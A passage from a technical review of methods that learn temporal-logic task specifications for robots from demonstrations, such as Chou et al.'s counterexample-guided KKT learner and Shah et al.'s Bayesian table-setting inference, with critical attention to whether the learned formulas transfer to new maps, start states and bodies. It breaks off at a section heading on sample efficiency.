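Chou and colleagues compared their KKT method with only one other, *TeLEx* by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, on the same kind of toy problem. *TeLEx* starts from a formula template in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements, and chooses the thresholds and time bounds so that the observed traces satisfy the formula as tightly as possible. Both methods received the structure "eventually visit the region" and had to find the region. Over several runs, TeLEx returned different boxes, all tight, while the KKT method recovered the true one.

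This result is fair but unsurprising, since the demonstrator was efficient, as the KKT method assumes. It also concerns only the fit of one region on the source map, so it is not evidence about transfer. Chou and colleagues warn about overfitted rewards, but none of their experiments includes an IRL baseline.

### Rejecting a formula with a cheaper route

The KKT conditions can detect whether a small shift in the path would save cost. They can't detect whether the robot could have skipped a stop altogether. To find the structure, the method therefore proposes formulas and tries to refute them:

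1. Propose the shortest formula that every demonstration satisfies and every stored counterexample violates, with regions that make each demonstrated path locally optimal.
2. For each demonstration, plan a route from the same start that satisfies the proposed formula at a clearly lower cost.
3. If such a route exists, store it as a counterexample and go back to step 1.
4. If no demonstration has such a route, return the formula.

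A cheaper route is evidence against the formula because an efficient demonstrator would have taken it if the formula were the whole task.

In the office example, the robot starts at the desk, fetches the mug from a shelf two moves away and returns, which takes four moves. Suppose the learner proposes "visit the shelf and the desk in any order", or F mug ∧ F desk. The robot satisfies F desk before it moves, so it could satisfy the whole formula in two moves by stopping at the shelf. The learner rejects the formula because the demonstrated route is twice as long as necessary. But if the robot starts on the far side of the shelf and passes it on the way to the desk, the demonstrated route is also the shortest way to visit both in any order, so the learner cannot rule out the wrong formula.

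The counterexample's cost must be clearly lower because demonstrators may be imperfect. If a demonstration costs C, a counterexample must cost less than C/(1 + δ), where δ bounds the fraction by which the demonstrator's cost exceeds the optimum. For human demonstrations of the simulated arm task, Chou and colleagues set δ to 0.7. The method then rejects a wrong formula only if it allows a route with a cost more than 41% lower than the demonstration's, so it can miss parts of the task when the demonstrator is inefficient.

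If δ is too small, the learner may reject the true formula, so overestimating δ is safer. Chou and colleagues estimate δ by fitting a statistical distribution to the costs of repeated demonstrations. With 25 imperfect demonstrations of the toy problem, the estimate was 0.008 and the true value was 0.007.

They prove that the loop returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, provided the grammar can express one, the demonstrations are locally optimal and the planner always finds a better route when one exists. The planner used in the experiments doesn't meet the last condition. For robots with complicated dynamics, it plans with a simplified model of the motion and refines the result with a numerical optimiser, which may fail to converge. If it misses a better route, the learner can accept a wrong formula. Several formulas may also be equally short and consistent with the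 demonstrations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop returns the one the demonstrator had in mind.

### One floor plan hides the order of two stops

The experiments with changed settings differ in how much people supplied. In all four, the learner knew the number of propositions.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Other things supplied | What the method inferred | Change before the new plan |
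|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plans | one on each of two maps | all regions, the cost, two special operators | structure | a third map |
| Simulated arm | two, by a person in virtual reality | approximate regions, the cost, two special operators | structure, small corrections to the regions | new start states |
| Simulated quadrotor | four | box-shaped regions, one of them on the ground | structure, regions, cost weights | new start and goal states |
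| Physical arm | one, by a person in virtual reality | all regions, the cost, two special operators, how many of each operator to use | structure | new furniture and object positions, a real robot |

In the floor-plan task, a point robot must visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The special operators are "avoid p", short for G ¬p, and "p before q", short for ¬q U p.

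With one demonstration, Chou and colleagues' learner accepted its first proposal. This formula requires the robot to avoid both obstacles, reach the coffee machine and the goal, and visit the mug before the coffee machine, but it doesn't require the robot to visit the coffee machine before the goal. On that map, the optimal routes under this formula and the true one are equally good, so no counterexample exists. Preferring shorter formulas doesn't help either, because both formulas have 14 nodes when written as a tree of operators and propositions.

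A demonstration on another map resolved the ambiguity. On that map, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, although going to the goal first would have been more efficient. With both demonstrations, the learner's first formula required visiting the three places in any order. The planner found a more efficient route that satisfied this formula, and the learner's next formula was the true one.

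These costs also imply that transfer would fail, although the paper does not test this. A robot that learned the task only from the single demonstration and then planned on the other map would go to the goal before the coffee machine, because its formula allows this order and the route has a lower cost. The formula fits its source map perfectly but produces the wrong behaviour on the other map. The gridworld studies ran into the same problem when the source map could not distinguish two tasks.

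Chou and colleagues then used the formula learned from both demonstrations to plan a route on a third map, and the route completes the task. This is real replanning, but it adds little evidence about the inference. The learner had already recovered the true formula, and a person supplied the regions on the new map, so the planner had the same input as it would have had with a handwritten specification. The test covers one route on one new map, with no success rate and no run with the incomplete formula or a learned reward for comparison.

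The choice of operators also affects transfer. The formula ¬desk U mug forbids the robot to be at the desk until it has the mug. The office robot starts at the desk, so it would violate this formula at the first step, but it could still satisfy F(mug ∧ F desk). If the only way to the coffee machine on a new map ran through the goal area, the learned formula would rule out every route, even though a person who asked for coffee would probably not mind the robot passing through. This strict reading of "before" was built into the grammar, and the demonstrations didn't have to support it.

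### Start positions matter as much as maps

The simulated arm has to press the button on a faucet, grasp a cup and bring it to a customer, keeping the cup upright once it has grasped it. A person recorded two demonstrations in virtual reality. The learner had six propositions, two of which were distractors: another cup and a region where the robot could hand the cup over. It needed three proposals, each of which took about 30 minutes:

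- The robot visits the button and the cup in either order before the customer, and the upright pose applies only from the moment it reaches the customer.
- The pose applies from the moment it grasps the cup, but the order of button and cup is still free.
- The button comes before the cup, which is the true formula.

Of the two demonstrations, only the one that started on the left revealed that the arm had to visit the button before the cup. From there, visiting the cup first would have been more efficient, so the planner found a counterexample to the middle proposal. From the right, the demonstrated order was also the most efficient, so the learner would have accepted a formula without the order if it had seen only that demonstration. A second start position can therefore expose a missing constraint, as a second map can.

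The learner ignored both distractors, although both demonstrations passed through the handover region. Passing through it didn't make the demonstrations less efficient, so the learner had no reason to include it in the formula. It would also leave out the printer in the office corridor, even if the task required passing it. The robot would then skip the printer in a building with a shortcut around it.

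The fit also made the boxes around the cup and the customer slightly smaller than Chou and colleagues' estimates, because a smaller box allows a larger multiplier, which accounts for some of the demonstrator's inefficiency. The change was small, and a plan that visits the smaller box also visits the larger one. They then planned trajectories from new start states in the same scene, and these completed the task.

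#### A quadrotor and a building

The quadrotor has to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. Its state has 12 dimensions, which cover its position, orientation and their rates of change. People supplied less in this experiment than in any of the others, so the learner had to find the boxes, the structure of the formula and the weights in the cost function, which trade path length against angular acceleration.

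With a single demonstration, the learner swapped the building with one of the regions to visit. This is partly harmless relabelling, because the propositions had no names. But the learner was also given the constraint that one particular proposition, the building, stands on the ground, and one flight was not enough to identify which box that was. With two or more demonstrations, it recovered the correct structure. With all four, it found the regions, structure and cost weights together in 44 minutes, and the structure and weights were exactly right.

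The method can also guarantee that a plan visits the true region, as long as that region is a box and the demonstrator was locally optimal. For a fixed structure and cost, it treats a point as inside the region only if every set of parameters that meets the KKT conditions puts it there, and the plan must pass through such a point. In the quadrotor experiment, the area that the method could classify with certainty grew with each demonstration until it matched the true regions.

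The authors then planned flights between different start and goal states in the same building, with the same regions. This is useful for a robot that has to repeat a task in one place, and a policy copied from the four demonstration flights could well fail at it. But it is a mild layout change, because the learned boxes stay valid. If the building moved, someone would have to supply its new position or fly new demonstrations. For both the arm and the quadrotor, the papers show example trajectories but do not report how many new states were tried or what share of plans succeeded.

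### A task learned in virtual reality and carried out by a real arm

The experiment in the journal version is the most demanding test of transfer among the four. A robot arm has to put a can of soup into an open box, carry the box to a blue delivery area without tilting it, and then put a packet of crackers into a box in a green delivery area. Chou and colleagues recorded one demonstration in virtual reality and defined 15 propositions, nine of which are about whether the gripper is near an irrelevant object such as a banana or a jug.

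The learner rejected 13 formulas before returning the true one, after five minutes in total. One did not require the soup to be in the box on delivery, and another required the upright pose at the wrong times. Two required the gripper to come near the mustard bottle, which had been in the way when the demonstrator put the soup in the box. In each case, the planner found a more efficient way to satisfy the formula, for example by not picking up one of the objects.

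The search for this task was narrowed considerably in advance. The learner was given an extra operator that combines G(q ⇒ p) with F q, so that q must happen at some point and p must hold whenever it does. It could use up to four copies of this operator, four "and"s, one "before" and one "eventually". The true formula uses all of these except the "eventually". Tight limits do encourage short formulas and help the learner ignore distractors, as the paper points out, but a user who doesn't know the task would not know what limits to set, and they are probably a large part of why the search took only five minutes.

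The test used a real table with different furniture and object positions. The locations of the delivery areas and the movable box were supplied, and a depth camera and an object-recognition network found everything else. Some estimated poses were wrong, showing the mustard bottle upside down and the jug turned by about 90 degrees, but they were accurate enough for this task. The planner computed a new trajectory from the learned formula, and the arm completed the delivery.

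This run uses a new layout and moves from virtual reality, where objects attach to the gripper, to physical grasping. A camera also supplied part of the labelling function, which makes the test more realistic than one in which people type in every region. However, the paper describes only one execution, and the rejected formulas were not used to plan on the real table, so we can't tell whether the new layout tested the learned rules. If the optimal plan on that table delivered the soup first even without the ordering rule, a formula lacking that rule would have produced the same behaviour.

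The learned formula is also stricter than the instructions a person would give. It requires the gripper to hold the movable box whenever the gripper is inside the blue area. If the crackers stood behind that area, the arm could not reach across it with an empty gripper, even though a person would allow this. One demonstration and one new layout are too few to reveal errors of this kind.

### Later work on choosing demonstrations and counting failures

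If the source layout and start position determine what a learner can infer, they are worth choosing deliberately. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this for unknown obstacles. They model the obstacle's boundary with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Their algorithm finds a boundary point where the uncertainty is high, then picks a start and a goal whose shortest safe route is likely to touch the obstacle there.

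In simulations of a wheeled robot on three obstacle maps, the algorithm correctly classified between 99.6% and 100% of sampled points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. For a simulated quadrotor, accuracy was 99.2% with the algorithm and 94.2% with random starts and goals. Qiu and colleagues learn the shape of obstacles, not temporal rules, and they did not test the result in changed environments. A version that learns formulas would have to request demonstrations in which breaking a suspected rule would give a more efficient trajectory, as it would have on the doubling-back map for the coffee machine.

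The KKT approach still depends on strong background knowledge. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), which deals with constraints that hold at every step, assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. It contrasts this with inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which can handle unknown dynamics but needs data on behaviour beyond the expert's. For whole LTL formulas, the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) still cites the work of Chou and colleagues and a 2018 method by Shah and colleagues as its examples of learning from demonstrations.

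*ILCL* comes much closer to properly measuring transfer. Its learner knows the task reward and receives features relevant to the hidden rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region. It infers the formula and its thresholds without a template. The evaluation used 1,000 trajectories from each policy trained in a new environment. The navigation tests used ten new maps, 1.5 times as large as the originals, with different numbers, sizes and positions of regions. The wiping tests used four wavy surfaces. The peg tests used holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, after demonstrations with tilts of at most 10 degrees.

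In these environments, the baselines violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs on every task, except that a hierarchical IRL method had a lower violation rate on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks but still violated the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task.

The authors attribute this figure partly to their counting method, in which a slip at a single step makes the whole run a violation, and partly to the policy learner, which can trade some rule-breaking for a higher reward. A separate check supports this explanation. For one of the learned peg formulas, only 11.2% of the runs that satisfied it violated the true rule. The formula seems to have transferred better than the policies trained on it.

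They also used a learned formula on a real arm, which inserted the peg with the hole tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. Each tilt required four hours of training on the robot but no new demonstrations.

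## Setting a dinner table from inferred ordering rules

Chou and colleagues' learner returns one formula, even when another fits the demonstrations equally well. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presents a learner that instead estimates a probability for each of many formulas, so a robot can plan with all the likely ones at once. In the main test, people set a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked the dishes, and the learner had to infer which pieces belong on the table and in what order to place them. A robot arm later set the same table from the inferred formulas. The group published counts of the robot's failures, which most of the earlier studies did not do.

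### Three kinds of rule

The learner builds a formula by joining clauses of three kinds with "and":

- Always, G p. For example, the person's wrists never come near the centrepiece.
- Eventually, c → F d. If the menu calls for the bowl (c), the bowl is eventually in its place (d).
- Order, c → (¬e U d). If the menu calls for the plate (c), the bowl is not in its place (e) until the plate is (d).

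People supplied the propositions, the labelling function and the candidates for each kind of clause. The menu is fixed before the task begins, and a clause applies only if its condition is true. The template therefore allows a modest form of transfer, because one formula can cover several menus.

The prior is the probability of each formula before any demonstrations. Each "always" or "eventually" clause is in the formula with probability 0.8. For the orderings, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. The first puts all the pieces in one sequence. The second shuffles them and cuts the sequence after each piece with probability 0.3, which gives several sequences with no order between them. The third arranges the pieces in branching trees, where each piece must come before everything below it.

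The likelihood favours restrictive formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. The authors treat these combinations as equally likely, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies its score by 2^N. In the gridworld studies, the score depended on how often random actions satisfied a formula. Here 1/2^N replaces that rate, and the learner needs no model of the environment.

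The authors call this likelihood "transferable across domains" for that reason. They mean that the learning method works in different domains, which is a separate claim from an inferred formula working on a new table. One drawback of the method is that a clause almost any behaviour satisfies counts as much as a demanding one.

There are too many formulas to score them all, so the learner uses Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current formula. It accepts changes that raise the score, and accepts those that lower it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop. It then estimates each formula's probability as the share of the 10,000 samples in which that formula appears. In the simulated tasks, sampling took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

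### How a habit becomes a rule

Suppose the task is to put out a plate, a bowl and a fork. The plate must come before the bowl because the bowl sits on it, but the fork can be placed at any time. The true formula has four clauses, one for placing each of the three pieces and one requiring the plate to come before the bowl.

If the demonstrator always places the plate, then the bowl, then the fork, a stricter formula that requires this exact sequence also fits the demonstrations. It adds "plate before fork" and "bowl before fork" to the true formula's four clauses, for a total of six. Each demonstration multiplies the strict formula's score by 2⁶ = 64 and the true formula's by 2⁴ = 16, so the odds in favour of the strict formula grow by a factor of 4 each time. With the prior that cuts a shuffled sequence, those odds start at 7 to 6 and rise to about 5 to 1 after one demonstration, 19 to 1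 after two and 75 to 1 after three.

If the demonstrator chose at random among the three acceptable orders, a given order would come up three times in a row only once in 27 attempts, so seeing it three times would justify some suspicion of a rule. But people have habits, and a habit produces the same evidence as a rule. If a habit were mistaken for a rule, a single demonstration with the fork placed earlier would correct the mistake, because the authors set the penalty for a failed demonstration high enough to cancel four successful ones.

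The problem grows quickly with the number of pieces. A fixed sequence of eight pieces has 28 pairwise orderings, while the true table-setting task has only three, so each repetition of the same sequence favours the fixed order over the true one by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

The real demonstrations produced a milder version of this error. With all 71 demonstrations and the tree prior, the most likely formula included a false rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke it. Shah and colleagues classify such a rule as "extra" instead of "incorrect", because it over-constrains the task without causing wrong behaviour. This is true as long as the robot can follow the stricter order, which a new environment may make impossible.

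*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) addresses the same problem in hand-written specifications. It builds a reward machine from a whole set of partially ordered plans to avoid prescribing an unnecessary order. However, this requires an abstract description of the environment, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

### How close the inferred formulas came

Shah and colleagues measure the similarity of two formulas by dividing the number of clauses they share by the number of distinct clauses in the two combined. In the three-dish example, the strict and true formulas share four of six clauses, so their similarity is 0.67. For a distribution over formulas, they average the similarities, weighting each formula by its probability.

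They tested the method on simulated navigation and on setting a dinner table. The extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), added the third navigation task.

| Task | Order to infer | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four waypoints | all four in sequence | up to 30 | exact formula with the larger sets and the separate-sequences prior |
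| Five waypoints | three in sequence, two free | up to 50 | true formula in the top five from 10 demonstrations |
| Five waypoints | none | 10 or more | true formula ranked first |
| Eight table pieces | dinner plate, small plate, bowl | 30 to 71 | true formula in the top five with the separate-sequences prior |

The similarity exceeded 90% in both domains. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2020) reports that the true table-setting formula was the most likely one with all 71 demonstrations. The tree prior, by contrast, had added the fork rule, so the choice of prior matters.

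In the navigation tasks, five threats moved to new random positions for every demonstration, so the learner had several layouts to compare. But the authors scored the formulas by their clauses and did not have an agent use the formulas to plan on another map.

Their baseline, TempLogIn, searches for signal temporal logic formulas and needs unacceptable examples as well as acceptable ones. With three clauses, it took 33 minutes and found none of the intended rules. With five or ten, it didn't finish within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the template makes the search easier, although the template also contains much of the answer.

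The extended version can also learn from unacceptable examples. Its test used 24 simulated air-combat missions, and an expert had judged whether the pilots achieved each of three objectives. In each round of four-fold cross-validation, the method trained on 18 missions and predicted the expert's judgements on the other six. With the separate-sequences prior, its F1 scores for the three objectives were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, but 18 examples are very few to train such a network.

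The formulas from all 24 missions also contained accidental conditions. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft, but the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. These events often accompanied low losses, so the learner included them. If a mission ended early with every friendly aircraft safe, the formula would wrongly count this objective as failed.

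### Planning with 25 formulas

A robot with a distribution over formulas needs a way to decide which ones to satisfy. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, propose four criteria:

- Most likely: satisfy the formula with the highest probability and ignore the rest.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: maximise Σ P(φ)s(φ), where P(φ) is the probability of formula φ and s(φ) is 1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if it does not.
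- Chance constrained: keep the most likely formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then apply the weighted sum to those formulas.

If the strict and true formulas are the only candidates in the three-dish example, the strict one has a probability of about 0.95 after two identical demonstrations, and the true one about 0.05. Placing the plate, bowl and fork in that order satisfies both formulas and scores 1. Placing the fork first satisfies only the true formula and scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. A minimum-regret robot therefore uses the demonstrated order, which is safe but inflexible.

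To plan, the method turns each formula into an automaton that tracks progress, then combines the automata into one reward machine. The machine gives the reward at the end, once it has determined which formulas the run satisfied. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as with any other reward machine.

For the table-setting test, Shah and colleagues chose the distribution learned from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, with an average similarity of 85% to the true formula. The true formula ranked only fourth. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a UR-10 robot arm with preprogrammed movements for handling the pieces.

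| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula failed because it lacked one of the true ordering rules, which is the opposite of the fork-and-spoon error. It failed about 50% of the time in simulation, as we would expect if the order of one pair of dishes were left to chance. Using several formulas fixed this because the robot also tried to satisfy formulas that contained the missing rule.

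Twenty physical runs without a violation are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The simulations estimate the failure rate much more precisely, although they used the same task model as the training. With the three criteria that combine formulas or their weights, the robot set the table in 20 different orders in its 20 physical runs, so it was not replaying one demonstrated sequence.

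#### A fallback when the expected order is impossible

Using the whole distribution is especially sensible in a new setting, where formulas that agreed on the source table may disagree. For example, if the robot could reach the fork's place only while the bowl's place was empty, the strict three-dish formula would be impossible to satisfy. If the robot kept only that formula, all its plans would fail equally and it would have no reason to put the plate before the bowl. With the whole distribution, any order that puts the fork before the bowl but respects the true rule scores −0.90, while one that breaks both formulas scores −1, so the robot can identify an acceptable plan even though the true rule has a low probability.

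This works only if the distribution contains a formula with the right rules. If every sampled formula includes the same false rule, the robot has no correct formula to use instead.

The main drawback is a larger planning problem. In the worst case, the combined machine grows exponentially with the number of formulas. Overlap among the formulas kept the table-setting machine to 3,025 states, but a machine for one formula needed only 193. Combining the larger machine with the 256 possible states of the table gave 774,400 states. On a new table with the same propositions, the robot could reuse the machine but would have to plan again over the combined states.

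The other drawback of using all 25 formulas is that the policy found fewer than half as many orders as either chance-constrained policy, because it took even unlikely rules into account. Using three or four formulas gave nearly the same failure rate with a much smaller machine, so the full distribution was not clearly the best choice for this task.

### The same table with a robot arm

The demonstrations and the robot runs differed most in the body doing the task. Six people had set the table by hand, while the robot used an arm that moved differently. A record of human wrist motion would have been little help to the arm, but the rule "plate before bowl" applied to both. This is evidence that an inferred specification can transfer from people to a robot.

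In the demonstrations, marks showed where each piece belonged, and these positions stayed the same even when the menu changed. The robot had to produce one fixed arrangement of all eight pieces. The papers report no systematic test of different starting arrangements.

The planner's model contained only eight facts, each recording whether one piece was in its correct place. Moving the table or a place setting would therefore not change the inferred formula or the planner's description of the task, but it would test whether the labelling function and the arm's movements still worked. The eight facts also left out the centrepiece, so the robot runs did not test the inferred "always" rule about avoiding it.

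Some trials varied which objects were present. When a piece was hidden, the robot placed the others and waited for it to reappear. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* (2020) describes a hidden fork, which the robot put in place once it became visible, and tests with pieces removed or stacked. These disturbances are useful, but there are no separate success counts for them. A hidden fork is also an easy case, because no other piece truly has to be placed after it. Hiding the dinner plate would be a better test, since the robot would have to hold back the small plate and bowl while placing everything else.

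Simulated placements succeeded only 80% of the time, so the policies also had to cope with failed actions. The authors used the same success rate in training and testing, so it did not introduce a change in dynamics. They did not compare their policies with a copied policy or a learned reward.

The experiment therefore supports transfer to a different body at the same table, with some tolerance for missing pieces. It provides no evidence about a second place setting, because the robot was not asked to lay one. MIT News quotes Ankit Shah as wanting future robots to repeat a demonstrated setting at "all other spots" when told to.

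### Asking about an unusual order

More demonstrations do not help much if the demonstrator repeats the same habit. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the task in the way it is least sure about, meaning the run whose estimated probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, and asks whether the result is acceptable.

In the three-dish example, the usual order satisfies both formulas and putting the bowl down first violates both, so asking the teacher about either order would not help the robot choose between the formulas. The useful question is whether the fork can go down first. The robot assigns this order only a 5% probability of being acceptable, but the other orders are even further from 50%. If the teacher accepts it, the strict formula loses nearly all its probability.

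The authors compared this approach with random actions and with further demonstrations, using the same number of runs for each. They simulated 200 tasks for each number of questions from one to six, with each task starting from two demonstrations. The informative questions produced formulas closer to the true one than either alternative did. Learning from demonstrations alone gave similarly confident distributions, but they matched the true formula less well. The authors suggest this happened because demonstrations were identical, as in the three-dish example.

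They then asked people to teach a robot to set a table with five pieces. Fifteen participants demonstrated the task in person, and 12 controlled the robot remotely. Each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then performed the task three times for each participant, and none of these 81 runs produced an incorrect table setting.

The robot's perfect success rate is weak evidence that the inferred formulas were correct, because the robot could set this table correctly with some wrong clauses. The median similarity was 0.83, and the true formula ranked first for only 16 of the 27 participants.

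Six of the participants taught a task in which the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was forbidden. The true formula ranked first for two of the six. Median similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the other task, though six people are too few for a firm comparison. Optional pieces are a good test of over-constrained formulas, because a learner can easily mistake something the teacher happened to do for a requirement.

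Shah's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), extends the method so that the robot can also choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a judgement. This allowed it to learn the true task even from a simulated teacher who did not choose helpful demonstrations. Shah's research statement, *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, reports that active learning came close to certainty about the true formula after eight runs in simulation, while learning from demonstrations alone struggled to match it with 50.

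The research statement also notes that people taught better through demonstrations than the simulated teacher did. People may deliberately vary an order to show that it doesn't matter. The simulations could therefore exaggerate how often the learner mistakes a habit for a rule, although the fork-and-spoon case shows that this does happen with human demonstrations.

*TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) estimates the probability that each step depends on another, then filters these estimates into a graph of required orderings. It uses the relative positions of objects instead of handwritten propositions, which reduces the work of writing propositions for a new task. It recovered more accurate graphs from fewer demonstrations than its baselines, but accuracy on the demonstrated tasks does not show that the orderings transfer.

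In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) search for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree and ask a teacher to label it. The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". In one example, the hint reduced the number of labelled traces from 20 to 16.

With a simulated teacher, the learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could request labels for any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could request them only for sequences possible in a particular environment.

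The smaller number is less useful for transfer than it looks, because the learner then treats two formulas as equivalent if they agree on every trace possible in that one environment. A teacher who wants the formula to transfer should therefore also answer questions about traces the source environment does not allow. For example, the robot could describe a dinner table with a missing plate or a blocked place and ask which orders would still be acceptable.

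## Timed formulas used to start learning in a second gridworld

The learners described so far mostly relied on demonstrations by a person or an expert. In *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Topcu (2019) instead let a robot learn by trial and error and use its early attempts as the traces. They infer a formula from attempts in a source gridworld, fit a formula of the same shape in a target gridworld, and use the match between the two formulas to copy learned values from the source to the target.

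The formula is also used differently here: it sets which parts of the past the robot remembers. The robot needs this memory because its reward depends on what it did earlier in the run. It doesn't need the formula to determine whether it has succeeded, because it receives a reward in both environments. The study therefore mainly tests warm starts, and only to a small extent tests whether an inferred formula stays valid elsewhere.

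In the first case, both environments are 9-by-9 grids. In the source environment, the robot must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the target environment, the regions are elsewhere and the stay must last at least 5 time units. The robot doesn't know where the regions are. At the end of the run, it gets a reward of 100 if it has done the task and −10 otherwise. It can go straight, turn left or turn right, and these actions go wrong 3% to 4% of the time.

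### From 46 lucky runs to a formula

Xu and Topcu write their formulas in metric interval temporal logic, which attaches a time window to each operator. For example, F[1,15] p means that p holds at some step from 1 to 15. A formula has at most four pieces. Each piece requires the robot to reach one rectangular region, remain in it throughout a window, reach it and stay for a while, or keep coming back to it. A piece can also be the negation of one of these requirements.

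In the source, the method works as follows:

1. The robot runs 10,000 episodes of Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step.
2. The runs with a positive reward get the label "good". There were 46 of them. The learner also gets 200 of the failed runs, chosen at random, with the label "bad".
3. A decision tree splits the labelled runs with one timed question at a time, such as "did the robot stay in this rectangle for 4 units, starting between steps 1 and 15?"
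4. The answers on the way to a "good" leaf, joined by "and", form a formula. If there are several good leaves, "or" joins their formulas.

The tree picks the question with the highest sum of two terms, the share of runs it classifies correctly and a bonus for informativeness. The bonus is

0.01 × (−ln P)/L,

where P is the share of all possible traces that satisfy the formula and L is their length. This is the same preference for strict formulas as in the lava gridworld, but much weaker. A formula that one trace in 500 satisfies earns 0.01 × 6.2/40, or about 0.0016. Classifying one more of the 246 source runs correctly is worth 1/246, or about 0.0041. In practice, then, the bonus mostly decides between formulas that classify the runs equally well.

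The inferred source formula is

F[1,15] G[0,4] green ∧ F[21,39] yellow.

In words, the robot reaches the green region between steps 1 and 15 and stays there for 4 time units, then reaches the yellow region between steps 21 and 39.

The formula sets the order only through its time windows, since the stay ends by step 19 and the visit to yellow counts only from step 21. The real task has no such windows, so a robot that starts its stay at step 20 and reaches yellow at step 35 completes the task but violates the formula. The method requires the parts of a formula to occupy separate time windows, which it fits to a few dozen early successes. The extra strictness does little harm in this task, because the robot can wait by turning on the spot and gets its reward only at the end.

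### The template crosses over, the contents do not

The robot then ran 10,000 episodes in the target, of which only 19 succeeded. Xu and Topcu kept the operators of the source formula and searched for new regions and time bounds that fitted the 19 good runs and 200 of the bad ones. The result was

F[5,18] G[0,5] green ∧ F[24,39] yellow.

The robot reaches the target's green region between steps 5 and 18 and stays there for 5 time units, then reaches the yellow region between steps 24 and 39. The inferred green region matched the true one exactly, and the inferred yellow region matched closely.

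The authors call this relationship logical transferability. A target task is logically transferable from a source task if two formulas exist, one for each set of labelled runs, that meet three conditions:

- Each formula classifies at least 95% of its own runs correctly.
- Neither formula exceeds the size limit.
- The target formula has the same temporal operators in the same places as the source formula, or consists of several such copies joined by "or".

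This is a lenient test. Of the 219 target runs, 200 failed, so a formula that rejects every run classifies 91% correctly. A formula could reject 10 of the 19 successful runs and still pass if it rejected all the failed runs. The definition also leaves out what the regions are and how far apart they lie. "Fetch the mug, then reach the desk" and "collect the parcel, then reach the door" would count as logically transferable however different the two buildings were. Xu and Topcu acknowledge that their measure is only qualitative and suggest a numerical measure of similarity as future work.

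The source therefore contributed only the template of the target formula. The regions, the time windows and the length of the stay came from target runs, sorted into good and bad by their reward in the target. The study doesn't include a run in which the tree built a target formula from scratch, so we can't tell whether the template helped.

### Copying values by stage, clock and position

Each formula becomes a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks. The target automaton has four stages. It leaves the first when the robot reaches green, the second when the robot has stayed there long enough, and the third when the robot reaches yellow. One clock runs from the start of the episode, and another starts when the robot enters green. Q-learning then treats the robot's state, the stage and both clock readings as one combined state.

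With readings from 0 to 40 on each clock, there are 4 × 41 × 41 = 6,724 possible memories for every state of the robot. Many of these can't occur, because the second clock never reads higher than the first. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) added clocks to handwritten reward machines and found the same thing on a larger scale, with their agents encountering orders of magnitude fewer combinations than the full product contains.

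For the warm start, the robot first learns the source task with the source automaton. The method then fills in the target's table of values, one entry at a time:

1. It finds the region that the robot has to reach next in the target, and the matching region in the source.
2. It picks the source position whose offset from the centre of its region is closest to the robot's offset in the target.
3. It picks the matching stage and, for each clock, the closest reading available in the source.
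4. It copies the values of all actions from there. This requires the robot to have the same actions in both environments.

The published coordinates show how rough the match can be. Suppose the target robot has finished its stay and is at the centre of the green region, at (5.5, 6.5). It is then 5 units above the centre of the yellow region, at (5.5, 1.5). In the source, the yellow region's centre is at (7.5, 6.5), so the matching point would be at a height of 11.5, well outside the grid. The method therefore picks a position at the top edge, only about 2 units from the centre of the region. As a result, the target robot starts its second leg with the values of a source robot that has almost arrived, and further learning has to correct them.

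### Sixty times fewer episodes, then six times fewer

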